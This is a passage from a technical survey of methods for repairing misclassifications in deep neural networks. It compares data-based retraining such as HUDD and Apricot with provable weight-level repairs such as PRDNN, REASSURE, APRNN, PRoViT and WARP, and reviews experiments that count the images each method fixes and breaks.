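SENSEI works during initial training, so it prevents failures rather than repairing a finished network. Gao and colleagues also tried something closer to repair. They trained a network normally, searched once for the image variants that were hardest for it, added them to the data and trained for five more epochs. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network gets right under every alteration tested. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks averaged 43.7% and those trained with SENSEI averaged 70.7%. On traffic signs, the figures were 78.3% and 88.2%.

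A fixed set of hard images may become less useful during retraining, because other variants become the hardest once the weights change. But with only five extra epochs, the retrained networks also had far less training on altered images, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A repair could repeat the search for the hardest variants after every epoch, but this would take more computing time.

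### Choosing from unlabelled images

Companies often have many new images but no labels for them. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues built HUDD to select the ones worth labelling (*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, 2020). Their industrial partner, IEE, makes car sensors, and one of its networks sorts images of a driver's eyes into eight gaze directions.

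HUDD first makes heatmaps of the network's inner layers for every failing image. It distributes the score of the chosen class backwards, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. Images that the network gets wrong for the same reason should produce similar heatmaps. For each layer, HUDD computes the distance between every pair of heatmaps and groups similar images into clusters. It then keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. Engineers can look at a few images from each cluster and try to identify the cause.

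Next, HUDD assigns new unlabelled images to the cluster with the most similar failure. Since even a harmless image is nearest to some cluster, each cluster c has a quota:

$$n_c = s\,N\,(1-A)\,\frac{|c|}{|F|}$$

N is the size of the test set, A is the network's accuracy on it, |c|/|F| is the cluster's share of all failures, and s is a factor that reflects the labelling budget (0.3 in the experiments). For the gaze network, with 132,630 test images and 96% accuracy, HUDD selected 1,615 of 72,500 new images. It then duplicated randomly chosen images until all clusters were the same size, so that rare causes would count as much as common ones. This gave 4,192 images to add to the 61,063 original images, so λ was about 0.06.

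Retraining raised accuracy on all six networks that Fahmy and colleagues tested, by between 0.3 and 30.2 percentage points. The largest gains came on two networks that had been trained on only six computer-generated faces and then tested on a different face, a clear case of missing data. HUDD's selection of images contributed little of that gain. Two simpler procedures labelled the same number of new images without using the heatmaps, and HUDD beat the better of them by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. Even that margin may overstate HUDD's advantage, because the failures that guided its selection came from the same test set used to measure accuracy.

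You and colleagues also describe HybridRepair, which spends the labelling budget on regions where the training data are sparse.

### Changing the training instead of the data

*Apricot* (Zhang and Chan, 2019) repairs a network without adding new images. It trains several submodels, each on a different part of the original training set, and uses them to decide whether to raise or lower each weight. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the network under repair, and averages 0.70 in the submodels that classify a failing image correctly and 0.40 in those that misclassify it. Apricot then raises the weight, towards 0.70 and away from 0.40. After adjusting the weights, it trains the network on the full original training set and repeats the cycle.

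Comparing weights like this makes sense only if the neuron in a given position has roughly the same function in every submodel. This is more plausible for Apricot's submodels than for unrelated networks, because Apricot derives them from the network under repair. Apricot raised accuracy by 0.35% to 2.81% on five networks. Sohn and colleagues object that it takes hours because it trains inside the repair loop. They also think it may not easily remove one particular confusion, such as cats labelled as dogs, because it is designed to improve overall accuracy.

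Editable Training prepares a network for repairs that it may need later. *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) adds two terms to the ordinary training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}} + c_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}}$$

During training, the method picks one of the network's answers and takes a few gradient steps to change it. L_edit is low if those steps are enough, and L_loc is low if they leave the network's answers to other inputs unchanged. The method then computes how the outcome of the edit depends on the weights before the edit, and adjusts those weights so that the next edit will work better. With small values of c_edit and c_loc, this training did not reduce performance on the main task in the paper's experiments, presumably because the networks had spare capacity. Large values would reduce it somewhat.

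If a network is already in use, this preparation means retraining it before correcting any mistakes. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) points out that the prepared network may not make the same predictions as the original. Keeping the two close requires holding an extra copy of the original in memory during training, which takes a lot of memory for very large models.

### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

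A network that trains only on its failures often loses abilities it had before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Sotoudeh and Thakur call the resulting decline "drawdown". It happens because the training loss is computed only on the failures, so it doesn't penalize changes that make other answers wrong.

Take a network with just two weights, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. The old data need $w_1$ to be 1 and don't depend on $w_2$. The failures need the two weights to add up to 3:

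$$L_{\text{old}} = (w_1-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{fail}} = (w_1+w_2-3)^2$$

At the start the old loss is 0 and the loss on the failures is 4. The old data put up no resistance yet, since their slope is zero at the bottom of their loss, and a well-trained network usually starts near that point. The slope of the failure loss is −4 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, both rise by 0.4, to 1.4 and 0.4. Now the gradients conflict:

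| | Slope for w₁ | Slope for w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | +0.8 | 0 |
| Failures | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Sum | −1.6 | −2.4 |

Training moves each weight in the direction opposite to its slope, so the old data pull $w_1$ down while the failures push it up. Training on the failures alone removes the downward pull and ends at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. This fixes the failures, but the loss on the old data rises from 0 to 1.

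Replay means continuing to train on old data alongside the new. In the example, each step uses the sum of the two gradients. $w_1$ rises more slowly than $w_2$ and later falls back, and after 50 steps the weights are within 0.03 of $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, where both losses are zero. Replay has shifted the repair onto $w_2$, which the old data don't use. Localisation in neuron-level repair has the same purpose, but it has to pick the weights before the repair begins, whereas replay corrects the update at every step.

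Replay can't remove every conflict. If fitting the old data also required $w_2$ to stay at 0, no pair of weights would fit both sets, and λ would determine how the error was split between them. Replay also protects only the behaviour that the replayed examples cover. If the replayed sample left out the old examples that depended on $w_2$, training would make the network fail on them, and the loss would not show it.

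### Data, labels and computing time

Fahmy and colleagues keep the entire original training set in the mixture to protect accuracy on inputs that the network already handles. Many engineers can't do that. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that the data may be private medical records or trade secrets, may have been lost, or may be subject to privacy rules that can force a company to delete them. *DeepPatch*, which proposes a repair method for such cases, warns that retraining on corrupted images alone may significantly lower accuracy on clean ones. Neuron-level methods also need some inputs that the network handles correctly, but usually far fewer, and I-REPAIR was designed to work without the training set.

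A method that makes images by altering labelled ones can reuse the original labels, provided the alteration keeps them valid. Gao and colleagues limited their alterations for this reason. For a set of face photographs, they left out changes to brightness and contrast because such images are very sensitive to colour. People have to label images collected in the field, and HUDD is designed to reduce that work.

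Training the whole network takes longer than adjusting a single neuron, but the difference is modest. In the trial by Qi and colleagues, 100 epochs of whole-network training took 1,457 seconds on a small network, compared with 650 seconds for adjusting a single neuron. On larger networks or harder data, it took only 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. The difference isn't larger because computing the slope for even one neuron requires running every image through the network and carrying the error back to that neuron. Retraining from scratch is much slower, and Sotoudeh and Thakur put the time at days or weeks for an image classifier with fewer than a million weights. Engineers may also have to repeat whichever kind of training they choose for several learning rates and values of λ.

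### Faults that more data cannot fix

One of the clusters that HUDD found in the gaze network contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network labelled some of them as looking up and others as looking up and to the left. It could not have classified them correctly because none of its eight classes was for looking straight ahead. The images came from a simulator, and the researchers based each label on the gaze angle it reported, so an eye looking almost exactly ahead still received one of the eight directions, depending on a tiny deviation. Adding thousands of such images would have trained the network further on nearly arbitrary labels, and changing a few neurons wouldn't have helped either. Fahmy and colleagues conclude that engineers must change the network itself in such cases, for example by adding an output class.

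Another cluster held images of closed eyes, which none of the eight directions describes. The diagnosis is less clear for two more clusters, which contained gazes close to the boundary between two directions. Fahmy and colleagues attribute these errors to an incomplete training set and expect retraining to help. But images with gaze angles just below and just above 67.5 degrees belong to different classes and may look practically identical. *HUDD* (2022), a later paper about the tool, suggests that borderline cases may also call for other measures, such as a second camera at a different angle.

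## What can be proved about a repair

Search and training can both end without correcting every failure in the repair set. Provable repair methods rule this out by expressing the required answers as mathematical constraints and solving for weights, usually within one layer, that satisfy all of them.

### Why training gives no guarantee

Training lowers only an average loss, so some failures can remain. An engineer can keep training until the network gets every listed input right. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur count even this as provable repair, since anyone can check the result. But training may never reach that point. In one experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur, fine-tuning on foggy digits was still stuck after half an hour, and the network did little better than guessing. Checking a finite list also doesn't prove that the network handles other inputs correctly.

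Solving for the weights directly is very hard in an ordinary network. The function σ, which replaces negative totals with zero, is a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A neuron with a ReLU is on if its total is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a linear region.

A weight therefore affects both the value a neuron passes on and whether the neuron is on. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling. As the weight changes, the output follows a straight line that bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. Finding suitable weights for one pattern of on and off neurons is easy, but nobody knows in advance which pattern the repaired network will have. With 100 neurons and 10 failing inputs, there are up to $2^{1000}$ combinations of on and off states. Good solvers skip most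 of them, but the problem is NP-hard even for a single layer, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, an exact repair method by Goldberger and colleagues could correct a small aircraft network on only three inputs after running for a few days. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends this kind of search from one layer to several, but the speed of the verification software it uses limits how far the method scales.

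### Separating the switches from the values

PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, avoids the problem by giving the two effects separate weights. It makes two copies of the network, an activation channel and a value channel. An input first goes through the activation channel, which keeps the old weights, and the program records which neurons are on. The input then goes through the value channel, where that record determines whether each neuron is on or off, regardless of the neuron's own total. The value channel's output is the answer. Before any repair, the two channels are identical, so the answers are the same as the original network's.

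The repair changes only one layer of the value channel. No neuron can switch, so the output for an input x is exactly

$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta$$

where Δ lists the changes to that layer's weights and $J_x$ contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. In ordinary training this formula holds only for tiny steps, but here it holds for steps of any size. It would fail if two layers changed at once, because their weights multiply each other.

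The required answers become linear inequalities in Δ. For example, "cat" must score higher than every other class. The repair is then a linear program:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_x\,(N(x) + J_x\Delta) \le b_x \ \text{ for every listed } x$$

Here $A_x$ and $b_x$ encode the inequalities for x, and the size of Δ is either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest absolute change. Standard software solves such programs in polynomial time. It either returns the smallest sufficient change or proves that no change to that layer of the value channel would work, which fine-tuning cannot do.

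### A two-weight repair by hand

Take a toy network that computes a score s from two features of a photograph, u and v. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog":

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(w_1 u), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(w_2 v - 1), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 1$$

Both weights start at 1. A dog with u = 0 and v = 4 scores −4, which is right. A cat with u = 1 and v = 2 scores −1, which is wrong. The repair must raise the cat's score to at least 1 and keep the dog's at −1 or below.

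With the switches fixed, changing the weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂ gives

$$s_{\text{cat}} = -1 + \Delta_1 - 2\Delta_2, \qquad s_{\text{dog}} = -4 - 4\Delta_2$$

so the constraints are $\Delta_1 - 2\Delta_2 \ge 2$ and $\Delta_2 \ge -0.75$. For the cat alone, lowering w₂ is the cheaper option because it counts double, and Δ₂ = −1 would be enough. But that would raise the dog's score to 0. The dog's constraint stops Δ₂ at −0.75, which brings the cat to 0.5, and Δ₁ = 0.5 supplies the rest. The total change is 1.25, and no smaller one satisfies both constraints.

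The new weights are w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.25. For the cat, the second neuron's total is 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5. An ordinary ReLU would turn this into zero, and the cat would score only 0.5. In the decoupled network, the activation channel still uses the old weight, so the neuron stays on and passes on −0.5, and the cat scores 1 as required. In an ordinary network, the smallest sufficient change is 1.5, and finding it requires solving one case with the neuron on and another with it off.

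Fu and Li (2021) point out in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that the decoupled network's output can jump. In the toy network, the second neuron switches on at v = 1, where its value is now 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The score therefore rises by 0.75 at that point, and two almost identical photographs on either side of it can get different labels.

### Repairing infinitely many inputs

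The same method can cover a whole range of inputs. Suppose a digit classifier must give the right answer for every amount of fog, from a clear image to a heavily fogged copy. These images form a line in the input space that crosses several linear regions. The output is linear within each region, so if it is within the required limits at both ends of a segment, it is within them along the whole segment. PRDNN finds all the crossing points and adds them to the list of inputs to repair. The repair doesn't move the regions, because their boundaries depend only on the activation channel.

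In one experiment, 100 such lines required 16,024 points. The method also works for flat two-dimensional slices, but in higher dimensions there are too many regions to list.

### PRDNN against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN with fine-tuning of all weights on three tasks. A nine-class image classifier had to correctly classify 752 photographs that networks often misclassify; its initial accuracy on them was 18.6%. A digit classifier had to classify every point on 100 fog lines correctly. An aircraft collision-avoidance network had to satisfy a safety rule at every point in ten slices of its input space. Where the table gives two figures, those for PRDNN are from two different layers and those for fine-tuning are from two training settings.

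| Task and method | Repair set | Accuracy lost on other inputs | Similar failures outside the repair set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, PRDNN | all right | 5.3 points | not tested | 8 minutes |
| Photographs, fine-tuning | all right | 15.4 or 13.4 points | not tested | 82 or 153 minutes |
| Fog, PRDNN | all right, proved for whole lines | 2.4 or 5.9 points | accuracy up 42.9 or 46.0 points | 11 minutes or 18 seconds |
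| Fog, fine-tuning | sampled points right | 31.4 or 3.2 points | accuracy up 37.7 or 60.0 points | 3 or 2 seconds |
| Aircraft, PRDNN | all right, proved for whole slices | none | 95% fixed | 21 seconds |
| Aircraft, fine-tuning | 181 sampled points wrong, up from 3 | 11.9 points | 96% fixed | stopped after 78 minutes |

PRDNN met its guarantee in every row, but the rest of the comparison favors it less than it appears to. On the photographs, the 5.3-point loss is for the best of ten layers, which the researchers chose using the same 500 or so images on which they measured the loss. Repairing all ten layers one after another took over four hours, longer than either fine-tuning run. For two of the layers, PRDNN proved that no repair existed.

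On new images of foggy digits, the better fine-tuning setting gained at least 14 points more than PRDNN. It took two seconds and lost less accuracy on clear digits than PRDNN did when it repaired the last layer. The other setting greatly reduced accuracy on the clear digits. PRDNN's advantage here is that it doesn't need such settings tuned and covers every point on the lines.

A more cautious kind of training, which changed one layer, penalised large changes and stopped early, did surprisingly well on the aircraft task. When applied to either of the last two layers, it fixed every unseen violation and caused errors on less than 1% of the inputs that the network had previously got right. However, the repaired network got between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, and on the photographs it barely improved on the original.

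These fine-tuning runs are also a weak version of network-level repair because they could replay only the correctly handled inputs in the repair set, not the original training data.

### REASSURE and the price of locality

A repair that makes the smallest possible change to a network's weights can still change its behaviour a lot. Fu and Li tested digit classifiers from which Goldberger's team had removed watermarks by making the smallest sufficient change to the output layer. Watermarks are images that an owner trains a network to label in an arbitrary way, so that the owner can recognise the network later. Removing one watermark lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 87.5%, and removing 25 lowered it to 6.7%, which is worse than guessing.

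Their own method, REASSURE, leaves the existing weights alone and adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region. It first finds the region that contains the failing input. A linear program then finds a correction p(x), itself a linear function, that makes the output right throughout the region with the smallest possible maximum change. A second small network, g(x), confines the correction to the region. It equals 1 inside and falls to 0 just outside. With K an upper bound on the size of the correction, the patch is

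$$h(x) = \sigma\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \sigma\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big)$$

Inside the region, g = 1, so the K terms cancel and h equals p. Where g = 0, both totals are zero or negative, so the patch has no effect.

The network in their worked example outputs $\sigma(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + \sigma(2x_1 - x_2)$, which must stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9) it outputs 2.6. Adding the correction $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$ lowers this to 1.7, and lowers the output at the worst corner of the region from 3 to exactly 2.

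Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists for a failing input and that regions not touching the patched one keep exactly the same outputs. If g falls steeply enough, the patch also keeps correct neighbouring regions correct. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found exceptions to the correctness claims. For example, if two failing inputs in one region have conflicting requirements, Fu and Li's tool returns a wrong repair instead of reporting the conflict.

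In image classifiers, the linear region around an image usually contains hardly any other images. Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits with REASSURE and found no improvement on 9,000 other foggy digits. A lookup table, which stores the right answers for the 100 images and overrides the network when one of them appears, gave the same result in under a second.

Fu and Li's results on digits are consistent with this. They took misclassified images from the test set, on which the original network scored 98.0%. After REASSURE repaired the network on 10, 20, 50 and 100 of these images, the scores were 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. If the test set has its standard 10,000 images, these images account for the entire gain.

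The patches are also large. For a digit classifier with 89,610 weights and biases, Tao and colleagues calculate that each repaired region adds 164,851 more. In another test, 500 patches made a network 2,117 times larger, and classifying one image then took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory.

A repair with a strict locality guarantee cannot fix unseen failures outside the listed regions, because it cannot change the network's output there. REASSURE can relax the guarantee by attaching the patch to an inner layer, where similar images have similar values. The guarantee then applies to distances in that layer, not between images. When Fu and Li did this for 50 misclassified photographs, accuracy on other photographs fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

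In the same experiment, retraining with the original data gave 82.1% accuracy, slightly better than REASSURE, but fixed only 96% of the listed failures in 100 epochs. Accuracy fell to 66.9% with fine-tuning without the original data, and to 68.9% with PRDNN. So a repair can be proved to fix all 50 failures and still lose 14 points of accuracy elsewhere, and access to the original data mattered more for accuracy than having a proof.

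### APRNN keeps the network as it is

PRDNN and REASSURE both change the network's structure. APRNN, by Tao and colleagues, changes only existing weights and biases. It keeps the calculation linear by constraining every neuron, for each listed input, to stay on or off as it is at a chosen reference point, normally the input itself. In the toy network, the second neuron has to stay on for the cat, so Δ₂ can't go below −0.5. The solution is then Δ₂ = −0.5 and Δ₁ = 1, a total change of 1.5.

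The added constraints can exclude every valid repair, so a failed attempt does not prove that none exists. Users can try again with other reference points. APRNN has more freedom than PRDNN in one respect, because it can change the biases of later layers as well as the weights of the chosen layer.

Regions need more care, because correcting the corners doesn't always correct the inside. In one of the paper's small examples, the output must not exceed 0.4 for any input between 1.5 and 3. Once the two endpoints are repaired, the network outputs 0.35 and 0.4 there but 0.532 at an input of 2, because a neuron switches in between. APRNN first adjusts the weights so that no neuron switches within the region. After that, checking the corners is enough, without listing linear regions.

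After repairing the 100 foggy digits, APRNN raised accuracy on the other 9,000 by 31.5 points and lost 1.3 points on clear digits. PRDNN gained 23.3 points and lost 2.1. APRNN also worked on an image classifier with 60 million weights, for which PRDNN ran out of memory. It repaired 50 foggy photographs in about 44 minutes and lost 1.3 points elsewhere. Accuracy rose by 19 points on unseen versions of the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog, which is an easy test.

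The strongest guarantee concerns the aircraft network, whose input has only five numbers. Tao and colleagues first repaired the network on 24 small boxes that contained violations of its safety properties. The repaired network satisfied the properties at all 169,625 other points where the original had violated them. But it violated them at 0.6% of about 284 million points where the original had been safe, or roughly 1.7 million points. They then divided the whole space covered by the properties into 27,600 pieces and repaired the network on all of them together in 102 seconds. This repair could not introduce new violations, because the proof covered every input to which the properties apply. The proof does not show that the network's other advice stayed good, since a network can satisfy five safety properties and still give bad steering advice.

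### PRoViT and the last layer

The last layer of a classifier usually has no σ after it, so its output is linear in its weights, and repairing it requires neither a second channel nor extra constraints on neurons. The class scores are $y = vW + b$, where v is the layer's input. For each listed image, the repair must give the right class a higher score than every other class. Nawas and colleagues use this linearity in PRoViT to repair vision transformers, which are image classifiers that divide a photograph into patches and process them as a sequence.

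The straightforward linear program is too large for a network with 1,000 classes. PRoViT shrinks it by changing only the weights for classes that appear in the repair set and requiring the correct class to score higher than every other class. For 700 images, this reduced the solving time from almost eight hours to 261 seconds. Another version of PRoViT fine-tunes the last layer until the network classifies every image in the repair set correctly. A third fine-tunes that layer briefly, then uses the linear program to fix the remaining failures. Ishimoto and colleagues compare RepTran with PRoViT.

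In one test, the repair set held 2,000 altered photographs from four classes, with rotations and bad weather.

| Repair of a large vision transformer | Accuracy lost on ordinary photographs | Accuracy gained on similar unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program on the last layer | 0.01 points | 43.8 points |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.22 points | 53.4 points |
| Both, one after the other | 0.08 points | 49.1 points |
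| Fine-tuning all layers | 76.8 points | 24.7 points |

The network started at 77.0%, so the last row shows that fine-tuning all layers destroyed nearly all of its ability. But that run trained only on images from four of the 1,000 classes, with nothing to stop the network from forgetting the other 996, and few engineers would repair a network that way. The better comparison is between the versions that change only the last layer, where ordinary fine-tuning did best on new images and the linear program did the least damage.

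The guarantee does not ensure low damage. On ResNet152, an older type of image classifier, the same linear program lost 11.3 points and fine-tuning the last layer lost 77.9. On VGG19, another older classifier, the losses were 1.0 and 56.0 points. All these repairs got the listed images right. Nawas and colleagues don't know why vision transformers are damaged so much less, so an engineer with a new architecture would have to measure the damage.

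### Protected inputs and fresh ones

A repair can also include correct inputs in its constraints and guarantee that they stay correct. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for two language models that classify text. The tasks were to judge whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The failures to repair were 47 to 108 texts that attackers had altered slightly to fool the models. WARP also protected 800 correctly classified reviews in the first task and 200 correctly classified sentence pairs in the second.

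WARP changes the second-to-last layer. A nonlinear function follows that layer, so the linear formula holds only approximately. WARP therefore solves for a small change, recalculates the slopes at the new weights and repeats until the model classifies every listed failure correctly by a set margin. The constraints on the protected inputs are also approximate. After the repair, 14 of the 800 protected reviews fell just short of the required margin in one model and 2 in the other, but both models still classified them all correctly.

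After repair with WARP, the model classified every listed failure and every protected input correctly in all four experiments. Hsu and colleagues also tested it on fresh texts that it had classified correctly just before the repair. The repair broke 7.3% and 8.6% of these in the two experiments on reviews, and 13.8% and 16.2% in the two on sentence pairs. The protected inputs can't be used to estimate this rate because the solver had to keep them correct, just as the repair set can't be used to estimate fixes. If the 800 protected reviews had been an untouched random sample, zero errors would have implied a break rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence.

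Protection still matters, because without any protected inputs, accuracy on the fresh texts fell to almost zero. Each text had only two possible answers, so the repaired model had reversed nearly every answer it previously got right.

WARP was more accurate than fine-tuning the whole model on unseen attacks (44% to 69%, compared with 36% to 57%) and about as accurate on fresh ordinary texts. A third method used gradient descent to train the same number of adjustable values as WARP. It kept accuracy on fresh texts at 97% or higher but fixed only 46% to 92% of the listed failures. Requiring the repair to fix every listed failure seems to have lowered accuracy on fresh texts, at least with so few adjustable values.

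WARP also proves that a repaired text keeps its label if the values entering the edited layer move by less than a certain distance. But it is hard to tell how far a changed word moves those values, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the label will survive a given change of wording. The bound is also conservative, since labels in random tests first changed at 25 to 400 times the proven distance.

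Other recent work tries to guarantee a property instead of a list of answers. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) repairs discrimination between individuals. Its method, ProF, calculates limits on the network's output for whole ranges of inputs and uses them to push the network towards consistent answers for inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. At best, the repair generalised to 95.93% of a full dataset and 93.16% of the input space.

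Fairness and aircraft safety suit this approach because engineers can write the requirement as a rule about ranges of numbers. Nobody can write such a rule for "every photograph of a cat", so a proof about an image classifier has to be limited to listed images or simple variations, such as the images between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. Only tests on new photographs can measure how well the repair works on other images.

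## Experiments that apply both kinds of repair to the same model

A fair comparison applies both kinds of repair to the same faulty network and tests the repaired networks on the same new images. Few studies do this, and those that do tend to put one kind of repair at a disadvantage, so the details of each setup matter as much as the scores.

### One neuron, one layer, one block or the whole network

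Qi and colleagues ran the simplest version in 2021, keeping the data the same and varying how much of the network could change during training. They used three sizes of ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. For each network, they computed gradients on 100 misclassified images and picked the neuron, the layer and the block with the largest gradients. Then they trained either one of these parts alone or all the weights for 100 epochs, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

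| What training could change | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| One layer | +0.16 | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| One block | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Whole network | +0.73 | −0.37 | +2.12 | +0.37 | +0.15 | +0.41 |

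Training a single neuron changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every case. Its best result on CIFAR-10 was a net gain of 18 correctly classified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. Training the whole network produced the largest gain in five of the six cases, up to 212 images, but it caused a net loss of 37 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

Qi and colleagues measured only accuracy in this trial, so the number of regressions is unknown. A net gain of 18 would be clear evidence of improvement with no regressions, but it could easily be due to chance with 218 fixes and 200 regressions.

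The 100 misclassified images came from the test set. Any advantage from this would have gone to the smaller repairs, because training the whole network needs no localisation. The smaller repairs still gained less than whole-network training in most cases.

A bigger limitation is that all four versions trained on the ordinary training set, not on the failures, so "network-level repair" here meant 100 more epochs of much the same training that had produced the network. ResNets can exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and these started at about 85%, so some of the gain may have come from training an undertrained network for longer.

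The neuron-level method was also weak, because it chose the neuron by gradient alone and trained it with the ordinary loss, without the explicit protection for correct answers that tools such as Arachne have. In their main experiment, Qi and colleagues also ran three existing neuron-level methods and three network-level ones on four networks. Neither group of methods was consistently more accurate, and the researchers again reported no regressions.

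### An early count of fixes and regressions

Sohn and colleagues had already counted both in 2019, when they compared the first version of Arachne with retraining. For CIFAR-10 they used a VGG16, an older image classifier. They deliberately cut its training short, and it classified 70% of the test images correctly. Each method received five training images of cats that the network labelled as dogs, plus 200 images that it classified correctly. Retraining ran for five epochs on these 205 images. The results are averages for the 10,000 test images.

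| | Fixed | Broken | Net change | Fixed outside the cat and dog classes | Broken outside the cat and dog classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 106 | 98 | +8 | 3 | 41 |
| Retraining | 549 | 452 | +97 | 316 | 356 |

Retraining broke more images than Arachne, and Sohn and colleagues conclude that it is more disruptive. But retraining also fixed five times as many images, and on both datasets it broke fewer per image fixed. For every 100 images fixed, retraining broke 82 and Arachne broke 92. On Fashion-MNIST, retraining broke 87 and Arachne broke 133.

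In the eight CIFAR-10 classes unrelated to the repair, the net loss of correct predictions was almost the same, 38 images for Arachne and 40 for retraining. However, Arachne changed the correctness of only 44 predictions in those classes, while retraining changed 672. An engineer who has to explain every changed prediction would much prefer Arachne's result, although accuracy alone gives no reason to.

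The definition of success can also reverse the ranking of the two methods. On another CIFAR-10 confusion, birds labelled as deer, retraining fixed 75% of the listed failures and Arachne fixed 44%. But Sohn and colleagues counted a run as successful if it fixed at least one of the five failures and broke none of the 200 correct images. By that definition, 20% of the retraining runs succeeded, compared with 80% of the Arachne runs, because a single broken image was enough to fail a run.

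Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that this retraining was very simple. It used five failures and no other training data. However, they chose the number of epochs by watching when test accuracy began to fall, which would have made the retrained network look somewhat better than it should.

### NeuRecover against retraining

In 2022, Tokui and colleagues used much more data for retraining. They set aside a fifth of the training images as a repair set and trained one network on the rest for each combination of three architectures and three datasets. To retrain the networks, they added the failures from the repair set and a sample of its correctly classified images to the original training data.

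They then retrained the network from its initial state for ten epochs, as before. They restarted because ten epochs had not been enough to finish training, so extra epochs would have raised accuracy even without the added images. But restarting can itself change many predictions, as Yan and colleagues found with two copies of one classifier. Some of the regressions in this experiment may come from the restart rather than the repair data.

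The first test had loose requirements and counted any fixed error. Averaged over the nine networks, retraining had a repair rate of 29% and a break rate of 4.5%, compared with 11% and 3.8% for NeuRecover. Retraining had the lower break rate on three networks. It also raised accuracy on all nine, whereas NeuRecover lowered accuracy on seven.

Before repair, an eight-layer network classified 7,458 CIFAR-10 images correctly and 2,542 incorrectly. NeuRecover fixed about 150 of the errors but introduced about 370 new ones, while retraining fixed about 970 and introduced about 825. Although NeuRecover introduced fewer than half as many errors as retraining, it left the network less accurate than before, so there seems to be little reason to choose it here.

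The second test had strict requirements and targeted a single type of misclassification, cats labelled as dogs in CIFAR-10 or shirts labelled as T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. The repair rate covers failures in the target class, while the break rate covers all classes.

| Network | Repair rate, NeuRecover | Repair rate, retraining | Break rate, NeuRecover | Break rate, retraining | Accuracy change in points, NeuRecover | Accuracy change in points, retraining |
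|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight layers | 12.4% | 35.9% | 1.8% | 12.7% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 4.9% | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 5.9% | 9.4% | 2.0% | 8.5% | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, eight layers | 8.2% | 22.5% | 0.5% | 3.1% | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 2.0% | 15.3% | 0.3% | 2.8% | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 2.0% | 9.2% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0.0 | +0.2 |

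NeuRecover's break rate here was below 2% on five of the six networks and 2.035% on the sixth, though Tokui and colleagues describe the rates as stably below 2%. Retraining broke 4 to 11 times as many images as NeuRecover did.

NeuRecover therefore does break fewer images than retraining, but its repair rates are very low. On the Fashion-MNIST VGG19, it fixed about 8 of 415 misclassified shirts and broke about 17 images across all classes. That is close to leaving the model unchanged, which would give a break rate of zero. Retraining fixed about 38 shirts and broke about 190 images.

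In the CIFAR-10 VGG16, NeuRecover fixed about 16 of 339 misclassified cats and broke about 40 images, while retraining fixed about 59 of the cats and broke about 400 images. The total number of correctly classified images still rose, by about 33 with NeuRecover and 123 with retraining, so NeuRecover must have fixed about 73 images in all and retraining about 523. Most of those fixes were in classes that the repairs did not target. The repair rate for cats excludes them, so comparing only the repaired cats with the broken images makes both methods appear to do far more harm than good.

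Tokui and colleagues call this mixture of unrelated fixes and regressions a "shuffling effect". Even within a single class, retraining corrected the predictions for many images and broke them for many others. Practitioners from more than ten companies agreed at an informal workshop that targeted repairs matter. One of their examples was a road sign classifier, where misclassifying a stop sign is much worse than most other errors.

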